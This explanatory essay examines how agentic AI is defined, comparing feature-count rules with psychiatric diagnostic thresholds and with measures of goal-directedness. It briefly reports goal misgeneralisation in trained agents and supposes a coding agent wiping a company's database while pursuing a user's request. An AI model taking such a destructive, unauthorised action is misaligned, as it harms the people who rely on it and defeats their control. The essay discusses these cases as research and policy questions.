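# Defining agentic AI by counting features, and the future systems such definitions may exclude

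## What is being defined, and why the boundary matters

Agentic AI usually means AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions with limited human direction. Asked to book a trip, compile a sales report or fix a fault in a program, such a system might search the web, open files or fill in forms. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that computer scientists have used the word "agent" in conflicting ways since the 1970s. In *Agentic AI*, an article from the French data protection authority, Darous (2026) dates the recent sharp rise in web searches for "AI agent" and "agentic AI" to November 2024. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that more than twice as many research papers used either term in 2025 as in the previous five years combined.

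Agentic AI has no universally accepted definition. Under many proposed definitions, a system is agentic if it has all, or enough, of a list of features such as goal orientation, tool use, multi-step reasoning or self-improvement. Whether this is a sensible way to draw the boundary depends partly on how the systems work.

### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a statistical model that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue a given piece of text, called the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens one at a time, and software converts them back into text. A model on its own does nothing more than this, so it cannot open a file, even though it can write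 a sentence about opening one.

A scaffold (many developers say "harness") is the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The scaffold puts the user's request into the prompt, along with descriptions of the available tools, such as one that runs a command on the computer. The model can then write either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run an outside function with particular inputs. If the model writes a tool call, the scaffold runs the function, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call, and a single user request can take hundreds of rounds. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka accordingly defines an agent as "the system that repeatedly calls the model inside an environment".

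In Codex, what looks like memory during a task is mostly the growing transcript, which the scaffold resends in full every round. When the transcript gets too long for the model, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version. So memory, which appears on many feature lists, may belong to the software around the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) includes this software in its notation for an agent, which is a pair of model and harness. The harness supplies observations, carries out actions, stores state and checks results.

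*Mind The Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of legal and policy definitions, argues that the most advanced model has zero agency when people use it only to generate text, while a smaller and older model is highly agentic once it runs in a loop with permission to change a database. This probably understates the model's importance, since a weak model in a loop will make little progress on a hard task, and Guo and colleagues argue that an agent's quality depends on both the model and the system around it. But the comparison does show that a definition has to classify the whole system, because the same model can be part of one product that qualifies as agentic and another that does not.

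Words like "choose" and "pursue" are unavoidable in writing about agentic AI. Staufer and colleagues use them as shorthand for computational processes, without implying intention or consciousness, and most of the technical literature can be read the same way.

### A thermostat, a chatbot and a coding agent

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off. It keeps doing this without supervision. AI textbooks have long treated it as the simplest kind of agent because it senses, acts and serves a goal. But it does not plan, and it cannot take on any other task.

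A chatbot without tools takes a message and returns text. ChatGPT was such a system when it was released in November 2022, according to Darous, and gained web browsing the following March. Such a chatbot can explain how to cancel a subscription and may reason quite well about the order of the steps, but the user has to cancel it.

A coding agent edits files and runs tests until they pass. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for one such product, gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". Claude Code might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Each result goes into the prompt and affects which tool call comes next, so the sequence is not fixed in advance.

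How much human direction the coding agent gets depends partly on its settings. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it edits a file or runs a command. In automatic mode, a classifier (a separate program that sorts actions by risk) reviews most actions in the background and blocks the dangerous ones, so the user can step away. The user can switch modes with a keystroke, and the product and model stay the same. This is a problem for any definition that treats autonomy as a fixed property of a product.

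### Three definitions side by side

OpenAI's developer page *Agents* describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, in a post for engineers, calls them "systems where LLMs [large language models] dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes them more broadly, saying that an agent must be able to take in and process input from its environment and act on it in ways that may affect that environment.

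The coding agent fits all three definitions. The thermostat fits a literal reading of the Commission's wording, although the Commission obviously has AI systems in mind. It doesn't fit Anthropic's definition because it contains no language model. It fits OpenAI's sentence taken alone, because it keeps the house warm on the owner's behalf, but OpenAI adds in the next sentence that agents use an LLM, which excludes the thermostat.

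Companies disagree more openly about whether chatbots count as agents. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that IBM and OpenAI exclude them. But the consultancy McKinsey tells readers that anyone who has asked a model for a sonnet already knows "a rudimentary version of AI agents".

There is also no settled difference between "AI agent" and "agentic AI". Many writers use the terms interchangeably, but the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, reserves "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents. To help clarify the terms, the OECD's paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* maps the features that existing definitions cite most often.

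### What depends on the boundary

Where the boundary is drawn affects what the public can find out. The AI Agent Index is a public record of deployed agents and of what their developers disclose about them. For the 2025 edition, Staufer and colleagues screened 95 candidates and documented 30, with 45 fields of information on each. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related fields. That count covers only the 30 systems that passed the screening, and a different rule could have raised or lowered it. The Index includes Claude Code but excludes GitHub Copilot, which Staufer and colleagues class as a narrow coding tool, so a reader who wants to know how Copilot's developer handles safety has to look elsewhere.

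Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare systems, have a related problem. Lassiter and Bent observe that people apply the word "agent" to a system that calls a tool, one that pursues an objective over many steps, and one that adapts its behaviour over time, although each needs a different kind of test. Even a well-run comparison can mislead someone who takes "agent" to mean "model". Guo and colleagues cite work in which researchers substantially raised a model's score on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, by redesigning only the interface between the model and the computer.

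Governments now write rules about agentic AI too. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer compares thirteen instruments that bear on it, dating from late 2024 to mid-2026, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China's Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026). If a rule attaches duties to the term, the boundary determines who has those duties. The EU's AI Act does not use the term and covers agents under its broader category of AI systems, which the European Commission considers sufficient. Agent-like properties still matter under the Act, because a model's autonomy and tool use can contribute to its classification as a model with "systemic risk", whose provider has additional obligations.

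How a product is labelled also matters to its buyers. CSIS is concerned with military purchasing, where a contract may call for "agentic capabilities" without further detail and suppliers can meet it with very different systems. The buyer may end up with little more than a chatbot, or with a system more autonomous than it expected. Sellers have reasons to call simple automation an "agent", which makes it sound more valuable, and to call a powerful system an "assistant", which helps it avoid scrutiny. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, has seen companies use "AI agents" for chatbots with no external tools. The confusion affects ordinary users too. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they could not tell how far it would go. The study calls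 this "prompt gambling".

### Four forms of definition

Under an all-required rule, a system must have every feature on the list. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), a study of which jobs agents might take over, uses such a rule with four criteria. The system receives a goal rather than a specified task, selects and uses tools by itself, keeps track of its state across steps, and delivers finished work with no human intervention along the way. The thermostat and the chatbot fail. The coding agent passes in automatic mode, but in manual mode it stops for approval before each edit, so on a strict reading it fails the last criterion.

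A minimum-count rule is more lenient. A system must have at least *k* of *n* listed features, and the choice of *k* can greatly change which systems qualify. The AI Agent Index applies such a rule to impact, where a system must meet at least one of three criteria: wide public interest, a developer worth a billion dollars or more, or a developer that belongs to certain industry or safety groupings. For agency itself, the Index requires systems to meet all four of its criteria. A definition can also combine the two approaches by requiring one core feature and leaving the others optional.

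Many official lists are neither, because they don't say how many features a system needs. Singapore's governance framework, which *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes, acknowledges that there is no consensus and then sets out what agents "usually" possess. The ICO names four capabilities (perception, planning, action, and learning with memory) that agentic systems are likely to show "to some extent", but its wording leaves unclear whether a system with two of the four counts. That is fine in an introduction for the public, but anyone who wanted to use the list as a test would first have to set a threshold.

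A graded definition measures how agentic a system is instead of classifying it as agentic or not. Lassiter and Bent use "agenticness", which has five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (consistency of memory and intent over time). The thermostat no longer poses a problem for the definition, because it can score low. Anyone compiling an index or writing a law that needs a yes-or-no answer must still choose a cut-off.

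A single-test definition replaces the list with one question: does the model choose its own next step? Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which prewritten code fixes the order of the steps, from agents, in which the model directs the process. The coding agent passes this test, but a program that puts every incoming document through the same twenty model calls fails it, even if the output is impressive.

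### Wrongful exclusion and wrongful inclusion

Wrongful exclusion is a definition's failure to cover a system that its purpose requires it to cover, and wrongful inclusion is its coverage of a system that its purpose gives no reason to cover. Both errors depend on the definition's purpose, so they can't be found by looking at the system alone. A theorist who wants a general account of how things sense and act has good reason to include thermostats, but a legislator who wants humans to supervise risky AI does not. Including them in the law would only burden heating engineers.

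*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) shows how selection criteria can depend on a study's purpose. The study examined 22 "agentic" systems, and one of its four requirements was that a system be publicly available. Public availability has nothing to do with whether a system is agentic, but the requirement was reasonable for that study because researchers cannot rigorously analyse a system whose details are secret. A safety law with the same requirement would miss every agent that a company runs only on its own premises.

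Osmond and Jego call the legal and policy texts they surveyed "simultaneously overbroad and underinclusive". They object in particular to the European Data Protection Supervisor's narrow use of "agentic AI", because a single model that acts over many steps with tools already carries the risks that matter. They warn that such systems could gain a "safe harbour". The warning is sound if lawmakers attach duties to the narrow term. So far the Supervisor's text is only a description with no binding force, as Osmond and Jego acknowledge, and it exempts nobody from any duty.

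Their own proposal also has a gap. Its definition of an agentic system includes "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails", and OpenAI's page has a similar clause. If this clause is a requirement, a system with no guardrails is not agentic, even though a safety rule has more reason to cover that system than almost any other. The same words are harmless in a manual for developers, where they serve as advice on how to build an agent.

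A definition's purpose also includes how long it has to last. The ICO uses the term "agentic AI" for language models and other foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) that are connected to tools. That excludes very little from a report on products on sale in 2026. But a statute may stay in force for decades, and by then developers may be building systems that pursue goals by quite different means.

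## What a minimum number of features does to a definition

A definition that requires only a minimum number of the listed features can include a system that lacks some of them. This looks safer than requiring every feature if developers may one day build agentic systems by quite different means. A new kind of system might have no separate planning stage, or nothing that looks like memory, and still qualify on its other features. But the rule can also admit systems that have very little in common.

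### Counting profiles

Suppose a definition lists *n* features. For a given system, let *x*₁ equal 1 if the system has the first feature and 0 if it does not, and score the other features in the same way, up to *x*ₙ. Under a minimum-count rule the system qualifies if

*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ ≥ *k*

An all-required rule is the special case in which *k* equals *n*.

A system's feature profile records which of the *n* listed features it has as a string of ones and zeros, so there are 2ⁿ possible profiles. A list of six features (goal orientation, planning, multi-step reasoning, tool use, memory and self-improvement) allows 64. Only one profile has all six, so one qualifies when the minimum, *k*, is 6. Six more lack exactly one feature, which makes 7 at *k* = 5. Fifteen lack exactly two, which makes 22 at *k* = 4, and twenty lack exactly three, which makes 42 at *k* = 3. *The definition and measurement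 of heterogeneity* (Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda, 2020) gives the general formula for psychiatric diagnoses. Its first example, generalised anxiety disorder, requires at least three of six symptoms, so it also has 42 qualifying profiles.

A list with no stated minimum doesn't settle which systems qualify. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (2025) looked for "a combination" of four properties. Of the 16 possible profiles, 11 qualify if two properties are enough, but only one does if a system needs all four.

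Any two qualifying systems must share at least 2*k* − *n* features, because each has at least *k* of the *n* features on the list. At *k* = 4 they share at least two, but at *k* = 3 they may share none. One might be a stock-control program that works towards a target, calls suppliers' systems and keeps records. The other might be a model that writes plans on request, reasons through them and learns from its own best answers, with no tools, no memory of past requests and no goal of its own. Both would be "agentic", though it's hard to see what useful statement could cover both.

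Even a high threshold does not guarantee that all systems in the class share a feature. At *k* = 5, any two systems share at least four features, but if six systems each lack a different feature, no feature is common to all six.

### The chance of leaving a system out

Suppose a definition ought to cover a certain kind of system, and each such system has each of the six features with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A system has all six with probability 0.8⁶, or 0.26, so a rule requiring all six wrongly excludes about three in four. A system meets a "4 of 6" rule with probability 0.90, the sum of the probabilities of having exactly six, five and four features (0.26, 0.39 and 0.25).

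A new architecture that can never show one of the six features fails the all-required rule, whatever other features it has. Under the "4 of 6" rule, it needs four of the remaining five features and passes with probability 0.74.

A lower threshold makes the definition include more systems that it has no reason to cover. The last column of the table is for these systems, each of which has any given feature with probability 0.3.

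| *k* | Qualifying profiles (of 64) | Features any two must share | Chance of passing, features at 0.8 | Same, one feature impossible | Chance of passing, features at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 22 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 42 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

On these invented numbers, four looks like a good compromise. Lowering the threshold to three admits few additional ordinary systems that belong in the class, and it lets in a quarter of those that don't. But it also helps the new architecture, so the best threshold depends partly on how much the definition's author cares about systems that do not exist yet.

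The same calculation applies when public evidence is incomplete. If a product has all six features and a reviewer has a 0.8 chance of finding public proof of each, the reviewer would list the product only 26% of the time under the all-required rule, but 90% of the time under "4 of 6".

### Features that come together

Assuming that features are independent is convenient but describes real systems poorly. A scaffold supplies tools, memory and repeated turns together, so a system with one of these probably has the others. In the extreme case, where a system has either all six features or none, it passes with probability 0.8 at every threshold from one to six, and the minimum-count rule loses its advantage.

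This matters most for new architectures. If a developer found a way to do without the scaffold, the system could lose several listed features at once. If it cannot have two of the six, its chance of passing "4 of 6" falls to 0.41, and if it cannot have three, the chance is zero. The 0.74 figure holds only if the new design differs from the old one in a single listed feature, and people usually use "new architecture" to mean a larger change than that.

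Features can also overlap in meaning. Planning, for example, means deciding on a series of steps, which is difficult without some multi-step reasoning. Published definitions divide these features differently. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) sets three requirements (an effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour and some maintained state) and includes multi-step planning in goal-directed behaviour. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review with five "key aspects", likewise treats breaking a task into smaller steps as part of being goal-oriented. Someone who merged such definitions into one list could easily count planning two or three times.

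Listing the same ability twice excludes no additional systems when every feature is required, but it can change which systems qualify when only a minimum number is required. If planning and multi-step reasoning always occur together, the six-feature list really has five abilities, one of which is worth two points. A system with that ability needs only two of the other four to reach the threshold of four, while a system without it needs all four. If each ability is present with probability 0.8, an architecture that can never have the doubled ability passes with probability 0.41, compared with 0.74 for an architecture that can never have one of six separate features.

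Double counting can also let systems qualify. The chatbot without tools might get one point for planning and another for multi-step reasoning, which overlaps with planning. If the conversation transcript counts as memory, the chatbot has three points and passes "3 of 6", although it cannot carry out any of its plans. If planning and multi-step reasoning were merged into one feature, it would have two points out of five.

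One remedy is to weight the features. Each *x* gets a multiplier, and the system qualifies if the weighted sum reaches some total. Two overlapping features could then count for half a point each. Somebody has to justify the weights, but that is also true of a plain count, which gives every listed feature a weight of one and every unlisted feature a weight of zero, usually with no argument for either.

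Making one feature compulsory, as a core feature, is a blunter remedy. If tool use is the core feature and a system also needs three of the other five, 16 of the 22 profiles still qualify at *k* = 4. At *k* = 3, a core feature guarantees that any two qualifying systems share at least one feature, which the plain count does not. But a system that cannot show the core feature fails whatever else it can do, just as it would under an all-required rule. The core feature therefore needs to be something that will still matter when the technology changes. "Affects the world outside the program" would probably last longer than "makes tool calls".

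Some definitions allow partial features rather than missing ones. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires all five of its elements: standing intent, situated perception, an appraisal of what is significant, constrained selection among actions, and feedback with revision. It calls this minimum "a floor, not a score" but accepts "partial structures" for each element. How demanding the rule is therefore depends on how little of an element a reviewer will accept as present. A minimum-count rule also requires this judgement.

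### Family resemblance

The idea that the members of a class need not all share a feature comes from philosophy. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that no single feature is common to all games. Some games resemble each other in one way and some in another, and he called these overlapping similarities family resemblances because the members of a family resemble each other in the same way.

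A few years later, the philosopher of biology Morton Beckner made the idea more precise. In Beckner's account, each member of such a class has a large but unspecified number of the properties on a list, many members have each property, and no property belongs to every member. Biologists call such a class polythetic. In a monothetic class, all members must have the same defining set of properties, and a rule that requires every listed feature always produces a class of this second kind.

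Unlike Beckner's account, a minimum-count rule specifies how many properties a member must have, which lawyers and index compilers need to know. It also drops Beckner's condition that many members have each property. If hardly any system had self-improvement, "4 of 6" would in practice mean "4 of 5", which is much stricter. Anyone who adopts a count should therefore check how common each feature is, and check again every few years.

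The anthropologist Rodney Needham brought the idea of polythetic classes into the study of societies in the 1970s. In *Discriminating Classes*, Barden (1976) summarises Needham's argument that some basic terms of social anthropology, such as "belief", distinguish very little because anthropologists had wrongly assumed that everything under such a term shares a feature. Barden largely accepts this about "belief", but adds that the principle behind a class need not be a feature of its members, and that such a principle could allow both monothetic and polythetic classes.

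For agentic AI, the principle could be the definition's purpose, such as finding systems that can do damage too quickly for a person to step in. A count is then defensible if the profiles it admits mostly serve that purpose. Family resemblance explains why a word can be useful even if the things it describes have no feature in common, but on its own it gives no reason to require four features rather than three.

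### Five symptoms out of nine

Psychiatrists have far more experience with counting rules than people who work on AI. The best-studied case is major depression in the DSM, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association. *Depression sum-scores don't add up*, a critical paper, describes a minimum-count rule that requires at least five of nine symptoms. At least one must be a core symptom, either depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure. The other seven symptoms are a change in weight or appetite, disturbed sleep, agitation or slowing of movement, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, poor concentration or indecision, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide.

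There are 227 qualifying profiles. A person can have at least five of the nine symptoms in 256 ways: 126 with exactly five, 84 with six, 36 with seven, 9 with eight and 1 with all nine. Of these, 21 + 7 + 1 = 29 are excluded because they include neither core symptom and draw only on the other seven.

MDedge's *Dr Robert Spitzer personal tribute* recounts a conversation in which Spitzer, who led the 1980 revision of the manual, said the minimum of five symptoms was a consensus among clinicians and researchers: "Because four just seemed like not enough. And six seemed like too much." In *Boundaries of Major Depression*, Kendler and Gardner (1998) interviewed female twins and tested whether the number of symptoms predicted further episodes in the same twin and depression in the co-twin. The risk rose steadily with each added symptom, with no jump at five, and even four or fewer symptoms predicted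 later episodes. They concluded that the diagnosis may be a convention imposed on a continuum.

Researchers have tested such thresholds in psychiatry. *How Many Criteria Should Be Required to Define the DSM-5 Mixed Features* (Zimmerman and Mackin, 2026) examined what happens when depressed patients need two manic symptoms instead of three to count as having "mixed" depression. It tested the lower threshold because studies requiring three symptoms had found so few cases.

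Critics of the depression rule mainly object that it gives very different patients the same diagnosis. The formula 2*k* − *n* gives 10 − 9 = 1, so any two patients must share at least one of the nine criteria. But several criteria combine opposites, so a patient who sleeps too little and one who sleeps too much both meet the criterion for disturbed sleep. *Depression sum-scores don't add up* reports that splitting these criteria into separate symptoms gives roughly 1,000 qualifying combinations, some of which have no symptom in common. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* cites a study that found 1,030 distinct profiles among 3,703 patients, with only 1.8% of patients sharing the most common one. The paper gives this hidden variety as one reason for the failure to find genes reliably linked to the diagnosis.

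A minimum count can also admit a weak case. For a depressive episode, the World Health Organization's ICD-11 requires five of ten symptoms, including at least one of two core symptoms. *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria* points out that a person could meet the symptom requirement by feeling down, having less sexual desire, being indecisive, sleeping a lot and gaining weight.

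Defenders reply that the number of possible profiles doesn't show how much actual patients differ. Nunes and colleagues point out that if 99.999% of patients had the same symptoms, there would still be 227 possible profiles. Real patients are far less uniform than that, but they do cluster. In three community samples, *Understanding symptom profiles of depression with the PHQ-9 in a community sample* found that eight profiles covered 55.6% of cases, and that the most common, at 25.2%, was the one with all nine symptoms. The gap between 25.2% and 1.8% is probably due largely to how finely each study divided the symptoms. A list of AI features also depends on how finely it is divided, since its author decides whether "memory" is one feature or three.

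The simulation study *Mental Illness Diagnostic Criteria Can Be Simplified With Higher Symptom Prevalence* shows how much correlation between symptoms matters. Under some assumptions about how common and how correlated the symptoms are, the two core symptoms alone perfectly reproduced the diagnosis of a depressive episode, so the other seven symptoms and the threshold of five made no difference.

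### How well clinicians agreed

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports how the American Psychiatric Association tested whether clinicians could consistently apply the criteria in the fifth edition of its manual. Two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, without knowing any earlier diagnosis, and then went through a computerised checklist of symptoms. The trials measured agreement with kappa, which is the agreement achieved beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two clinicians each diagnose depression in 30% of patients, they would agree on 58% of patients by chance alone (9% where both say yes and 49% where both say no). If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29.

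That is close to the real result. For major depression in adults, the pooled kappa was 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35), and the four sites ranged from 0.13 to 0.42. A kappa of 0.28 is "questionable" on the trial's own scale. The kappa for post-traumatic stress disorder was 0.67.

The trials don't really suggest that the counting rule is why clinicians disagree about depression. Alcohol use disorder requires at least two of 11 symptoms, which allows 2,036 profiles, about nine times as many as depression. At the Houston site, which tested both, kappa was 0.40 for alcohol use disorder and 0.25 for depression. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance, but there's no sign that more profiles mean less agreement. The trial report points to the variety of depressed patients and to the other disorders that many of them have. One clinician may diagnose both depression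 and post-traumatic stress, while another attributes all the symptoms to the trauma. An editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, adds that the criteria cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The strongest philosophical defence of the depression criteria is hard to transfer to AI. In *DSM disorders and their criteria* (2017), the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler distinguishes two ways to understand such a list. On the constitutive view, having the disorder is nothing more than meeting the criteria. On the indexical view, which Kendler favours, the criteria are signs of a disorder that psychiatrists do not yet fully understand, and relying on them can lead to misdiagnosis. *The Phenomenology of Major Depression and the Representativeness and Nature of DSM* found that textbooks from 1900 to 1960 described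 18 symptoms and signs of depression, of which the DSM's criteria cover 10. On the indexical view, this incomplete list may still be enough for diagnosis if the 10 are good signs.

The features of agentic AI may not be signs of anything further. If a statute defines any system with four of six features as agentic, calling such a system agentic can't be a misdiagnosis, though the definition may suit the statute's purpose badly. Anyone borrowing Kendler's defence would have to name what the features are supposed to predict, such as how often a system causes harm that nobody catches in time. They could then look for a threshold in accident records, as Kendler and Gardner looked for one among twins.

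AI systems also change much faster than patients. The finding that a few profiles cover most cases of depression is reassuring because next year's patients will probably resemble this year's. The common profiles of AI systems result from design decisions, and developers can abandon them within a year or two. Evidence about today's products is therefore little help in predicting how a count would treat a new architecture, even though its treatment of new architectures was the main reason to prefer a count.

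Developers can also change their products to stay below the minimum. If legal duties begin at four features, a company could avoid them by removing memory from its product or selling the memory as a separate add-on. This is an argument for requiring a core feature that a product can't lose without becoming useless to its buyers.

The field tr ​ial method would work well for software. Two reviewers could independently score the same fifty products against a definition, and a kappa would show whether they interpret the criteria the same way. They would have an advantage over clinicians because they can repeat the same task under the same conditions. They would first have to agree on each product's settings, such as manual or automatic mode for a coding agent.

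## Goal orientation, multi-step reasoning and self-improvement as criteria

"Goal orientation", "multi-step reasoning" and "self-improvement" each have several meanings, so two reviewers who agree on a product's settings could still score it differently. Some meanings fit almost any program and others almost nothing on the market, so the choice of meaning can matter more than the number of features a definition requires.

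### Whose goal counts

A coding agent that works on failing tests gets its goal from a user's instruction. Training can also give a system a goal that it pursues without instruction. And a system might form a goal that came from neither its user nor its developer.

Published definitions tend to blur the distinction between choosing goals and pursuing them. Lassiter and Bent describe goal-directed behaviour as the capacity to form, understand and achieve objectives, which leaves it unclear whether a system that only achieves other people's objectives qualifies. *Emergence of Agentic AI* says a system should generate "strategic objectives", but this mostly means splitting up a task, which a coding agent does whenever it decides to read an error message before editing a file. Schneider (2025), in *Generative to Agentic AI*, quotes OpenAI's description of systems that "pursue complex goals with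 limited direct supervision" and takes it to mean that an agent may choose its own problems. That interpretation goes beyond the quoted phrase, since a builder can work unsupervised on a house that the client chose.

A reviewer can test for a user-set goal by changing the task and checking whether the behaviour changes with it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test, asking OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to find its way through small mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal square in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the now-useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. They suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

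Habits learned in training can amount to a goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts the CoinRun experiment, in which agents learned to play a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles competently, but ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Nobody had given these agents an instruction, so they had no user-set goal. But they consistently headed for the end of the level, so training had given them a goal, although not the intended one. Whether they had formed it "themselves" depends on what that word means.

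*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows formally that this can happen whenever two goals lead to the same behaviour in training. A reviewer therefore has to test a system under unfamiliar conditions to find out which goal it has acquired, and this can take a lot of testing. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, far more than anyone compiling an index of products is likely to attempt.

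Goals that a system forms itself are even harder to test for, because someone has to start the system. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) adapted a game in which players choose one of six potions and work out its recipe by trial and error. They compared 175 people with five models, each of which played 50 times. People explored gradually and differed from one another in what they learned, while most of the models either kept repeating one recipe that worked or did surprisingly badly. The models chose their goals from a menu, and only because the prompt told them to.

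More open-ended experiments have a similar difficulty. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes agents with no assigned task, which settled into one of three patterns: building projects, investigating their own methods, or philosophising. But *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) found that the tasks an agent generated for itself depended heavily on the prompt's wording. If a small rewording changes the goals, they belong at least partly to whoever wrote the prompt. A safety rule that covered only agents with self-formed goals would also miss a coding agent that wipes a company's database while trying to do what its user asked.

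### Putting a number on goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better the system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming it has a particular goal than by assuming it acts randomly.

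Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation begins with a causal model, in which the cheese's position affects the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The researcher then proposes a goal as a utility function, *U*, which here is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

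Next comes a prediction of how a mouse with this goal would behave at each level of competence. For each level, the method assumes the most random behaviour that still achieves the corresponding average utility, so as to assume nothing else about the mouse. With a single choice between two moves, this gives

P(towards) = exp(*β*) / [exp(*β*) + exp(−*β*)]

where *β* represents competence. At *β* = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as *β* grows it goes towards the cheese more and more reliably. The researcher picks the *β* that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is log 2 (about 0.69, using natural logarithms), which makes the predicted probability 2 / (2 + ½), or exactly 0.8.

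The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same quantity for a coin flip:

MEG = (0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because *β* halves to compensate. If the goal is unknown, the researcher can search a class of utility functions and take the highest score.

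A perfect score is easy to get. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since it is just as predictable. So does a thermostat that always switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm, if the proposed goal is a comfortable room. The maximum rises with the number of decisions, so a coding agent that makes a hundred two-way choices could score 69, and so could the thermostat after a hundred switches. A legal definition such as "agentic means a MEG above 10" would therefore make sense only if the statute also specified the task.

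### What the score cannot show

A system's score for goal-directedness depends heavily on which variables the researcher chooses. If the class of possible goals is wide enough, any program that always gives the same output for the same input is perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model against the text it writes would not be very informative. They also treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, rather than as evidence that the system has none, because the system may be pursuing something that nobody thought to include.

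Even perfect behaviour can score lower if the goal is easy. One experiment used a small grid world and an agent that always acted optimally. As the target grew from one square to as many as four, the agent's score for reaching it fell, because more ways of behaving would have done well.

MEG also cannot show where a goal came from or whether it would persist under different conditions. On CoinRun's original levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" predict the same moves, so they would get the same score. Calculating MEG also requires running different behaviours in the system's environment, which an outside reviewer of a commercial product can rarely do, and the calculation may be infeasible for large problems.

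Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and that a score only shows how well a chosen model fits a system. If a maze contains no cheese, random wandering is as good a strategy for a mouse as any other. Its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is then zero, which seems right, but zero is also the highest score possible in that maze. They also ask how finely to describe the goal, which could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. If two mice compete, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

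This objection is probably too pessimistic about the measure, because two reviewers who start with the same causal model and the same proposed goal will get the same number. But it works well against a definition that only lists "goal-oriented" as a feature, since such a definition specifies neither a causal model nor a goal.

A later measure deals with a different problem, which is that a system can fail because it is incompetent and not because it lacks a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

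(actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full capability − random performance)

One of their tasks was to build the tallest tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly wrong readings. They first tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build if it estimated heights as accurately in the full task. Suppose random towers average 15.0 cm, full use of the model's ability would give 16.2 cm, and the model actually builds 15.9 cm. Its score is 0.9 / 1.2, or 0.75. A model that estimates heights poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of its ability.

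Most of the eight models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to today's agents, but the method is still useful. It works only where a researcher can split a task into parts and test each part separately, and it covers only goals that someone else has set.

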